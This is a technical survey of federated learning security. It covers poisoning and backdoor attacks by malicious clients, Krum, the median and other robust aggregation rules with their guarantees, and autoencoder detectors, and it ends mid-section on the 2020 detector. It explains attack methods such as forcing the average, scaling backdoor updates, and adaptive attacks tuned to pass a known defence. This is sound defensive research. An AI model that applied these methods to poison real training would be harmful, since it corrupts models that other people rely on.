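# Detecting malicious model updates beyond Krum with machine-learning detectors

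## Training a model with participants who may be malicious

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only an update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into one shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the words they type are useful for training but too private to copy to a data centre. Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the bank WeBank have since adopted the method.

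*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sizes of federated learning deployment. A phone-scale system has between a few thousand and billions of clients, and the server picks a tiny fraction of them for each round. A system of institutions has up to about a hundred clients, and all of them take part in every round.

In either case the server never sees the data, so it cannot check that an update came from honest training. Researchers use "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing, for a client that may send anything. Such a client may be malicious, but *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) also lists failing hardware, software faults and corrupted local data as causes.

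### One round of training

At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to the participating clients. Client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples, arrives at new parameters $w^k_{t+1}$, and returns the update $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$. The server then takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the participants hold between them. McMahan and colleagues call this federated averaging. Studies of attacks often give every client the same weight, which makes the sum a plain mean.

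A mean has no defence against a single bad value. Take ten clients with equal weights and look at one parameter. Nine honest clients send updates of about 0.1 each, 0.9 in total. The attacker who controls the tenth client wants the average to be −5, and so sends 10 × (−5) − 0.9 = −50.9. The server computes (0.9 − 50.9) / 10 and gets −5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general case. For any weighted sum with non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, and any vector $U$ that the attacker would like the server to adopt, client $n$ can force the result $U$ by sending

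$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

The formula uses the honest updates $V_i$, but a rough estimate of them works nearly as well. An attacker who estimates their total as 1.0 when it is 0.9 sends −51 and gets an average of −5.01 instead of −5.

Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could cancel the attack by setting the attacker's weight to zero if it could identify the attacker. An update of −50.9 among values near 0.1 is easy to spot. Krum, the rule they proposed, keeps the single update closest to its nearest neighbours, so it would never choose this one. But later attackers learned to send updates that stay within the spread of the honest ones.

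### Honest clients differ too

Honest participants can send very different updates. If one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts, their phones will send different updates even though both people are honest. Such data is called heterogeneous, or "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues define it in terms of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. If the examples were assigned to clients at random, the loss on one client's data would on average equal the loss on all clients' data. With heterogeneous data, one client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss.

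Experimenters imitate this by dividing a standard image dataset unevenly among clients. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the clients into as many groups as there are image classes and sends each image to its own class's group with probability $q$. With ten classes and $q = 0.5$, half the cat pictures go to the "cat" group and each of the other nine groups gets about 5.6% of them. Another common method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller value of the parameter $\alpha$ makes the mixes more uneven.

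González and colleagues point out that when heterogeneity makes honest updates diverge, robust rules discard some of them as outliers, and training suffers. Heterogeneity also makes attackers harder to detect. *FedSurrogate* (2026) attributes the failure of Krum's guarantees to honest variation that looks like adversarial noise. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) observed that an honest client with unusually many examples of one label pushes the model towards that label, much as an attacker would if they wanted the model to overuse it.

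### What attackers aim at, and what they alter

An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only on inputs that contain a trigger the attacker chose. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, gives the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a particular sticker on it. Backdoor attacks are one kind of targeted attack, and some other kinds need no trigger. For example, Jia and colleagues had malicious clients label pictures of unripe bananas as cucumbers.

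Khan and colleagues rate backdoors as much weaker than untargeted attacks, since they affect only some inputs. That is fair as a measure of damage, but backdoors are also much harder to notice. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and no defence. Averaged over six backdoor attacks, the model gave 99.32% of triggered images the attacker's chosen label. Its accuracy on clean images was 53.27%, against 52.71% when the researchers removed the four malicious clients by hand, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

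Attackers also differ in what they tamper with. In data poisoning, a client changes its training examples, by swapping labels or adding triggers, and then follows the training protocol. In model poisoning, the client alters the update itself before sending it. Model poisoning gives the attacker more power, as the −50.9 shows, but a data-poisoned update still comes from real training. Jia and colleagues note that FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, cannot in principle catch a client that poisons its data and then follows the protocol.

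Many backdoor attacks manipulate both the training data and the model update. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), the attacker trains a model on backdoor data and then enlarges the update so that it survives averaging. With 100 equally weighted clients, averaging divides each update by 100, so the attacker first multiplies the update by about 100. One attacker, selected in one round, brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls replacing the whole shared model this way less realistic in practice, and a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as later rounds of honest training overwrite it.

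### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In federated learning, this knowledge can range from what every client receives to how the defence works internally.

| What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| The shared model and one client's own data | Poison the data, reverse the update's sign, send noise |
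| The data and updates of all the clients under the attacker's control | Estimate what an honest update looks like, and coordinate |
| The aggregation rule | Search for the most harmful update that the rule still accepts |
| Every honest update in the round | Measure the honest spread exactly and stay inside it |
| The defence's settings and any private data it uses | Rehearse against a copy of the defence until the attack passes |

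The rows do not always come in this order. An attacker may know the rule but see no honest updates, which Khan and colleagues call partial knowledge. Dou and colleagues use the same phrase for an attacker who knows neither the rule nor the honest updates. Seeing every honest update is difficult in practice, since the attacker would have to eavesdrop on the other clients or on the server. Researchers assume this access as a worst case, and Blanchard and colleagues assumed it from the start.

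An adaptive attacker is one who knows the defence, wholly or in part, and designs the attack around it. On the scale above, adaptation starts with the aggregation rule and is complete in the last row. One way to do it is to train the malicious model on two objectives at once:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{ano}}$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ rewards accuracy on both the ordinary task and the backdoor, $L_{\text{ano}}$ penalises whatever the defence treats as anomalous, such as distance from the other models, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter.

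The detector built by Kim and colleagues, which tests each client's model on ten clean images held by the server, shows how much the last row matters. They let an attacker who knew the method adjust both the direction and the size of the malicious update. The backdoor worked on 0.37% of triggered inputs when the attacker did not have the ten images, and on 94.91% when it did. A claim that a defence withstands adaptive attacks therefore means little without knowing what the attacker was allowed to see.

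### Tolerating bad updates and finding out who sent them

The server can respond in two ways. It can replace the average with an aggregation rule that a minority of clients cannot shift far. The simplest is the median, which takes the middle value for each parameter. In the ten-client example, the median stays near 0.1 whatever the tenth client sends, and the server doesn't need to identify who sent −50.9. Alternatively, the server can run a detector, a procedure that labels or scores each client or update as malicious, and then drop the suspicious ones or give them less weight.

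The line between detection and robust aggregation is not sharp. FLTrust weights each client by how well its update agrees with one the server computes on its own small dataset. Dou and colleagues classify it as detection, while Jia and colleagues classify it as robust aggregation. The distinction depends on whether the server ends up with an assessment of particular clients that it can act on.

The obvious response to a client judged malicious is to exclude it. Dou and colleagues argue that aggregation rules cannot fully undo an attack because the malicious clients stay in the system and contribute again in the next round. But their own experiments exclude a flagged client only for the current round. An attacker may send malicious updates in some rounds and honest ones in others, and permanently banning every flagged client would also remove honest clients flagged by mistake.

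Identification also makes repair possible. Once a detector has named the culprits, a method called FedRecover can rebuild a clean model from stored records, by estimating what honest updates would have been, without training again from scratch. And the naming can come late. Jia and colleagues' system, FLForensics, starts after deployment, when somebody has noticed an input $x$ that the model wrongly gives the label $y$. The server has kept the global model and all updates from every tenth round or so, and computes for each client $i$ an influence score

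$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)}$$

where $g_t^{(i)}$ is the client's update, $\alpha_t$ the learning rate and $\ell$ the model's loss when $y$ counts as the right answer. The score is high if the client's updates pushed the model towards the mistake. Honest clients with many examples of label $y$ score high as well, so the server computes a second score with a random input in place of $x$. Those honest clients score high on both, attackers mainly on the first. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method classified between 98% and 100% of 100 clients correctly under three attacks, at a cost of about 15 gigabytes of stored updates. It needs a known victim, however, and by then the backdoor has already worked once.

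### How to measure a detector

The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that the detector flags. The false negative rate is the share of malicious clients that it passes. Detection accuracy is the share of all clients that it classifies correctly, and if a fraction $m$ of the clients is malicious, it equals

$$1 - \big[m \times \text{FNR} + (1-m) \times \text{FPR}\big]$$

Two more measures, accuracy on clean test data and attack success rate, apply to the finished model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output.

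Suppose 30 of 100 clients are malicious, the default in several of Dou and colleagues' experiments. A detector with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% flags 7 honest clients and misses 6 malicious ones. It is right about 87 clients. Other detectors can reach the same 87% with quite different mistakes:

| Honest clients flagged | Malicious clients missed | False positive rate | False negative rate | Detection accuracy | Malicious share of accepted clients |
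|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 10% | 20% | 87% | 6 of 69 (8.7%) |
| 13 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 18.6% | 0% | 87% | 0 of 57 (0%) |
| 0 of 70 | 13 of 30 | 0% | 43.3% | 87% | 13 of 83 (15.7%) |

A detector that never flags anybody scores 70%.

Real detectors with similar accuracy can also differ in how well they protect the model. Dou and colleagues tested several on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image collection, against a distributed backdoor in which each malicious client plants one piece of the trigger. FLDetector, FLAME and DeepSight all had a detection accuracy of 0.87, but the backdoor succeeded on 45%, 11% and 9% of triggered inputs, respectively. With FreqFed, which had an accuracy of 0.85, it succeeded on 63%. Part of the difference comes from defenses other than detection. FLAME, for example, also shrinks large updates and adds noise to the combined model, which can weaken a backdoor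 that the detector missed.

Missed updates also accumulate over repeated rounds. Training on Tiny-ImageNet lasted 2,000 rounds, with an attack in every round. If a detector misses a fifth of the malicious updates, spread evenly across clients, each malicious client still gets about 400 updates into the model. Small gains in detection can therefore make a large difference to the attack's success. Kim and colleagues compared two versions of their detector. The version that caught 84% of malicious clients left an attack success rate of 29%, while the version that caught 94% left less than 1%.

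False positives also do harm, because each one discards honest data. With no attackers present, FLAME rejected 43% of honest participants on CIFAR-10. The final model reached 72% accuracy, compared with 84% using a detector that Dou and colleagues developed, which rejected nobody. FLAME also adds noise, which may account for some of the 12-point gap.

Most of the detectors named so far apply a test that their designers fixed in advance. A learned detector, such as an autoencoder or a classifier, gets its scoring function from data and might pick up patterns that no fixed rule describes. How useful learned detectors are depends on which ones can flag malicious updates, how well they work once an adaptive attacker knows about them, and whether combining a detector with a robust aggregation rule protects the model better than either does alone.

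## Krum and other statistical rules, and why they fail

Blanchard and colleagues named Krum, the best known of the statistical rules, after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire. To run Krum, the server needs only the current round's updates and an upper limit $f$ on how many of the $n$ clients are malicious.

### How Krum chooses an update

Two colluding clients can defeat a rule that adopts the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends an extreme update, which pulls the average away from the honest updates. The other sends an update at that displaced average, where the total squared distance is lowest.

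Krum avoids this trap by ignoring distant updates. For each update $V_i$, the server finds the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to it, a set written $N_i$, and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

The server uses the update with the lowest score as the aggregate and discards the rest. The time needed to compare every pair of clients grows with $n^2$ and with the number of parameters.

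Krum requires $n \ge 2f+3$. When $n$ is exactly $2f+3$, each score covers $f+1$ neighbours. At most $f-1$ of a malicious update's neighbours are also malicious, so its score includes at least two honest ones. Attackers therefore can't get an update selected by forming a tight cluster far from the honest updates.

In an example with five clients and $f=1$, each score covers the two nearest neighbours. Each update is a single number, and the honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3.

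| Update | Score when the attacker sends 10 | Score when the attacker sends 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Honest, 1.0 | **0.02** | 0.0125 |
| Honest, 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.0325 |
| Honest, 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Attacker | 154.9 | **0.005** |

When the attacker submits 10, Krum picks 1.0, close to the honest mean of 1.075. If the attacker instead submits 0.95, which lies between two honest values, Krum picks that. The immediate damage is small, since 0.95 is only slightly further from the honest mean than 1.0 is. But the attacker has decided the whole update for that round and can try again in the next.

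### What the 2017 guarantee promises

Blanchard and colleagues never claimed that Krum always picks an honest client. They proved that its choice points, on average, in roughly the right direction. Write $g$ for the true gradient, $d$ for the number of parameters and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the honest noise in each parameter. The guarantee is

$$\langle \mathbb{E}[\text{Krum}],\, g \rangle \ge (1-\sin\alpha)\,\lVert g\rVert^2 > 0, \qquad \sin\alpha = \frac{\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

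where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point broadly the same way, and

$$\eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

A second part of the guarantee limits how much the chosen update can fluctuate. The idea behind the proof is that a malicious update can be chosen only if its score is no higher than any honest client's, so it cannot be much farther from the honest updates than they are from one another.

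The proof assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, which rules out heterogeneous data. It also assumes that the noise is small compared with the gradient, so that $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g\rVert$. In the five-client example, $\eta$ is 4.24. With the honest values' standard deviation (0.15) as $\sigma$ and their mean (1.075) as $g$, the left side is about 0.63, so the condition holds even though Krum can pick the attacker. With 20 clients and $f=4$, $\eta$ rises to 9.55, and the honest noise must stay below about 10% of the gradient's length.

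That gets harder as training goes on, because the gradient shrinks towards zero near a good model while the noise may not. Clients can reduce the noise by computing each update from more examples, but reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) compared the noise in real gradients over the first 100 steps of training with the maximum allowed by the guarantee for MultiKrum, an extension of Krum. This limit falls as $f$ grows, and an adversary can break the guarantee when the noise exceeds it.

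Privacy protection makes matters worse, because clients often add random noise to their updates to prevent anyone from inferring individual records. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proves that no aggregation rule can then meet a noise condition like the one in Krum's 2017 proof throughout training, since the added noise stays the same size while the gradient vanishes. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Krum may still work when it isn't met, but the 2017 proof doesn't guarantee it.

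### Median, trimmed mean and MultiKrum

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied the median and the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Both treat each parameter separately. For each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the $\tau$ largest and $\tau$ smallest values, with $\tau$ at least $f$, and averages the rest.

MultiKrum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest Krum scores. It is the same as Krum when $m=1$ and the plain mean when $m=n$. Implementations use different values between these two. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) uses $m=n-f-2$, while $m=n-f$ keeps as many updates as there are honest clients.

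The five-client example gives these results, against an honest mean of 1.075:

| Rule | Result when the attacker sends 10 | Result when the attacker sends 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, $\tau=1$ | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| MultiKrum, $m=4$ | 1.075 | 0.99 |

Every robust rule works well against the crude attack, but the plain mean comes closest to the honest mean under the subtle attack. The robust rules are less accurate there because they either drop the honest client at 1.3 or take no account of how far out it is.

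Some defenses combine these rules. Bulyan, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes it, applies Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ candidates and then takes their trimmed mean. It needs at least $4f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ attackers, so a system of 20 can tolerate at most four.

### One number for robustness

To compare rules, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the robustness coefficient $\kappa$. An aggregation rule $F$ has coefficient $\kappa$ if, for any updates and any set $S$ of $n-f$ clients that might be the honest ones,

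$$\lVert F(V_1,\dots,V_n) - \bar V_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} \lVert V_i - \bar V_S\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar V_S$ is the mean of the updates in $S$. The left side is the squared error of the aggregate, and the sum on the right, divided by $|S|$, is the variance of the honest updates. A smaller $\kappa$ gives a tighter bound on the error. When the rule selects the attacker's update at 0.95 in the example, the squared error is 0.0156 and the honest variance is 0.0219, a ratio of 0.71. $\kappa$ must be at least as large as the largest ratio that any set of updates could produce.

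It matters because it carries over to the trained model. Suppose the variance of the honest clients' gradients never exceeds $G^2$. Then after $T$ rounds of gradient descent, the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss is at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that shrinks as $1/T$. At an optimum this squared gradient would be zero, but more training shrinks only the $1/T$ term, so the bound never falls below $4\kappa G^2$.

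For Krum, Allouah and colleagues proved

$$\kappa \le 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

With $n=20$ and $f=4$, the bound is $6 \times (1 + 4/12) = 8$. It applies to a slight variant of Krum, which scores each update on its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, counting the update itself. This is one more neighbour than the original uses, which can change the outcome. In the five-client example, the variant picks 1.1 when the attacker sends 10, and the honest 1.0 when the attacker sends 0.95.

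Practitioners generally preferred MultiKrum to Krum, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (February 2026). They defined $\kappa^*$ as the smallest coefficient that is valid for a given rule, and bounded it from above and below. With 20 clients, Krum's upper bound falls from 8 to 7.8, while MultiKrum's is 4.4 with $m=n-f$. When attackers are few, MultiKrum's guarantee is better than Krum's once the server averages more than about 17% of the updates.

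With 20 clients and four attackers, Krum's true coefficient lies between 1.29 and 7.8, and MultiKrum's between 1.33 and 4.4. Because these ranges overlap, the new result does not prove that MultiKrum is strictly better than Krum, and the preference for MultiKrum still rests partly on experiments.

Other rules have better guarantees than either. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) proposes one based on the Huber estimator, a classical statistical method that limits how much any single value can affect the result.

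| Rule | Upper bound on $\kappa$ | With $n=20$, $f=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, 2023 bound | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 8.0 |
| Krum, 2026 bound | $(\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 7.8 |
| Median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 7.1 |
| MultiKrum, $m=n-f$ | $\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2$ | 4.4 |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 2.7 |
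| Huber-type rule | $\frac{2f}{n-3f}$ | 1.0 |
| Lowest value possible for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.33 |

The last row holds because the server cannot tell which clients are attackers. Suppose 16 clients send 0 and four send 1. If the four that sent 1 are the attackers, the honest variance is zero and the rule must return exactly 0. If the attackers are instead four of the clients that sent 0, the server sees the same 20 numbers, so the rule still returns 0. But the honest mean is then 0.25, and the squared error is a third of the honest variance.

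Krum has another weakness that adding clients does not fix. It returns a single client's update, so that client's own deviation is never averaged out. With one attacker among 1,000 clients, the trimmed mean's coefficient is at most 0.006, while Krum's is still at least 0.998.

### Shifts that stay within the honest spread

All these guarantees limit the attacker's influence relative to how much honest updates vary. For Krum with 20 clients and four attackers, the worst-case error is between 1.1 and 2.8 honest standard deviations. In a large model, this allows a large deviation, because honest variation adds up over all the parameters. With a million parameters and honest noise of 0.001 in each, two honest updates are typically about 1.4 apart. Krum cannot reject updates for deviating that much without also rejecting honest clients.

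An error that is tolerable in one round becomes serious when repeated, because malicious clients can coordinate to push the same way every time, while honest noise is random and largely cancels over many rounds. If the noise in the aggregate has a standard deviation of 1 per round, its total after 100 rounds is typically about 10. A steady shift of 0.5, unremarkable in any single round, adds up to 50. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, describe attacks of this type as the strongest then known for settings where all clients draw on the same distribution, and report that these attacks broke most earlier robust methods.

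An aggregate can stay within a bounded distance of the honest mean and still point the wrong way. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) proved this, and its attacks defeated both Krum and the median in experiments with 11 or 12 of 25 clients malicious. The danger is greatest late in training, when the true gradient is shorter than the error the rule allows.

The less noisy honest updates are, the smaller such a shift must be to go undetected. Local momentum reduces this noise by having each honest client send a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that momentum removes the lasting error due to noise, which rules without momentum cannot avoid. This is also part of the case for detectors that follow each client from round to round. But momentum averages away only the randomness within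 each client's data, so differences between clients remain.

### When honest clients hold different data

Heterogeneous data weakens Krum by making honest updates differ more from each other. Krum's guarantee bounds the squared error by $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates, so doubling their standard deviation doubles the allowed error. Heterogeneity also means that choosing a single update harms training even when nobody attacks.

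Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an odd number of clients, where about half have the value +1 and the rest have −1. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum and the median each return either +1 or −1 because no client has a value near the mean.

They then trained image classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One experiment had 20 honest clients and a dataset in which some digits were much rarer than others. The second had a balanced dataset and 25 clients, five of them malicious. These five sent only copies of one honest client's updates, which gave that client's data too much weight.

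| Rule | No attackers, same distribution | No attackers, heterogeneous | 20% malicious, same distribution | 20% malicious, heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.79% | 98.75% | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Median | 97.72% | 80.36% | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% | 93.16% | 91.53% |

Without any attackers, differences between clients' data lowered accuracy by eight percentage points with Krum and 17 with the median. The models lost accuracy on the rare digits, and any model below 90% had learned only the two or three most common ones. Computing updates from larger batches does not solve this, because it reduces the noise in each update but not the differences between clients' data.

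With attackers, Krum fell to 37%, although every malicious update was a genuine one, so no test of individual updates could have rejected them. The plain mean did best, but a single extreme update would have ruined it. Centred clipping lost almost nothing to heterogeneity. It starts from a guess at the mean and limits how far each update can move the result from that guess, so every client keeps some influence. Much of Krum's failure here therefore comes from selecting one client, which a better statistical rule can avoid.

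### Nearest-neighbour mixing

To handle heterogeneity, Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server randomly divides clients into groups of size $s$, averages the updates in each group, and passes the averages to Krum or another rule. The averages differ less from one another than the original updates do. But one malicious client contaminates its whole group's average, so the share of bad inputs can be up to $s$ times the share of malicious clients. The result also depends on the random grouping.

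*Fixing by Mixing* replaces the random groups with nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update by the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself:

$$Y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} V_{i:j}$$

where $V_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th nearest update to $V_i$. It then applies the chosen rule to $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$. In the five-client example with the attacker at 10, all four honest values become 1.075, and Krum returns the honest mean exactly. With the attacker at 0.95, at least three of the five mixed values become 0.9875, and Krum returns that instead of 0.95. Mixing dilutes the attacker's contribution without identifying or removing it.

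The theory guarantees that a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ has, after mixing, a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1)$$

Mixing helps when attackers are a small share of clients. With four attackers among 100 clients, it lowers Krum's bound from 6.3 to 2.4. With four among 20, it raises the bound from 8 to 18, so the bound gives no reason to mix in the second case. Gaucher and colleagues have since generalised the mixing step.

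The experimental results are much better than that bound suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and extremely heterogeneous data, and ran five attacks against each rule. Under the worst attack for each method, Krum alone reached 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten digits. Krum with bucketing reached 36%, and Krum with mixing 70%. Mixing raised accuracy from 19% to 75% for the median and from 27% to 79% for the trimmed mean. These figures are the highest accuracy at any point during training, so they overstate how well every method performs. Even the best is well short of the 98% that the same model reached without attackers.

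They also show how poorly $\kappa$ predicts practical performance. For 17 clients and four attackers, the bound is 3.9 for the trimmed mean and 8.3 for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Yet the geometric median without mixing kept 58% accuracy under its worst attack, about twice the trimmed mean's. A worst-case bound covers arrangements of updates that may never occur in training, so a lower bound does not guarantee a better defence against real attacks.

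### The error that no rule can remove

Better rules can narrow the gap to the theoretical limit, but they cannot pass it. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out where it lies. They describe heterogeneity with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is client $i$'s loss, $\mathcal{H}$ the set of honest clients and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}$ their average loss, then for every model

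$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}\rVert^2$$

$G$ measures disagreement that persists even at the best shared model, and $B$ measures how much the disagreement grows further away from it. For a class of well-behaved losses whose curvature is at least $\mu$, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

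$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

and even then the loss of the final model can exceed the best achievable by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

A server can in principle tolerate any minority of attackers when $B=0$. The limit falls to a third of the clients when $B=1$ and to a sixth when $B=2$. For 20 clients and four attackers, the middle factor in the error is 0.33 when $B=0$ and 0.5 when $B=1$, and it grows without bound as $B^2$ approaches 3.

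Weak rules lose their convergence guarantee at much smaller values of $B^2$. Ruan and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a rule of coefficient $\kappa$, with or without momentum, has an unavoidable worst-case error proportional to $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. Their convergence guarantee requires $\kappa B^2$ to be below 1. With the best possible coefficient of 0.33, $B^2$ can be as high as 3, the value at which every algorithm fails. With the coefficient of 8 proved for Krum, the limit on $B^2$ is only 0.125.

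The proof of the general limit extends the ambiguity in the example of 16 zeros and four ones to a whole training run. One group of clients has data that fits one model, and another group has data that fits a different one. Either group could contain the attackers, and any compromise between the models is wrong in at least one of the two cases. These attackers compute correct gradients for misleading data in every round, so checking their consistency over time would not expose them.

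A learned detector that uses only the updates faces the same limit, however sophisticated it is. To do better, it needs outside information about what honest training looks like. Ruan and colleagues leave methods that assign trust scores to clients out of their analysis because these typically rely on clean data at the server, which is often unavailable. Training a detector beforehand on examples of honest updates also brings in outside information, but its value depends on how closely those examples resemble honest updates from the clients the detector will screen.

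## Detectors trained in advance, an autoencoder and a classifier

Before federated training begins, a server with some data of its own can produce honest updates by training a model on that data, and malicious updates by attacking that model. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) fitted a detector to honest updates alone, so that it flags whatever looks different. *Enhancing Robustness in Federated Learning by Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Quan, Lee and colleagues, 2022) trained a classifier on both honest and malicious updates.

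### How reconstruction error works

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error

$$\text{Err}(w) = \lVert w - \tilde w \rVert^2$$

where $w$ is the input and $\tilde w$ the rebuilt version. The code is too short to hold everything, so the networks keep the patterns that recur in the training examples. Inputs unlike those examples come back distorted, and *FL-CLEANER* (2025) gives this as the reason why autoencoders are useful for finding anomalies.

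An autoencoder's reconstruction error measures how unusual an update is, so it can miss a harmful update that isn't unusual. Suppose an update has two parameters, and honest clients always send nearly equal values, such as (2.0, 1.9). An autoencoder with a one-number code can store the average and return it twice. It rebuilds this update as (1.95, 1.95), with a squared error of 0.005, and an attacker's (2, −2) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 8. But it rebuilds (−2, −2) perfectly, although that update pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. A nonlinear autoencoder trained on positive values may well rebuild (−2, −2) badly, but this isn't guaranteed.

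In *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019) first tried the idea on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,500 people. Each writer was one client, so the data varied from client to client. Each round involved 20 clients, 30% of which misbehaved. Whole updates were too long for the autoencoder, so they took 3,000 values at random from the last convolutional layer. They trained the autoencoder on updates that the server had collected earlier.

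They tried two ways of using the errors. The gentler one reduces a client's weight in the average as its error grows:

$$A_k = \frac{1+\text{Err}_k}{1+\min_j \text{Err}_j}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{n_k A_k^{-2}}{\sum_j n_j A_j^{-2}}$$

If 14 honest clients have an error of 0.1 and six attackers have an error of 0.9, all with the same amount of data, the attackers' combined weight falls from 30% to 12.6%. If the attackers' errors are 9 instead, it falls to 0.5%. Because 1 is added to each error, differences between small errors barely affect the weights.

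The stricter method drops every client whose error is above the round's average, and it produced a model almost as accurate as one trained without attackers. Both methods beat the geometric median by 10% or more under an attack that reverses the sign of the parameters. Krum did badly throughout, which Li and colleagues attribute to it choosing a single client when clients' data differ.

### The 2020 detector and its scores

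The 2020 version uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a probability distribution over codes instead of one code. A code $z$ drawn from that distribution $q(z \mid w)$ goes to the decoder, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid w)}\,\lVert w-\tilde w(z)\rVert^2 + \text{KL}\big(q(z\mid w)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

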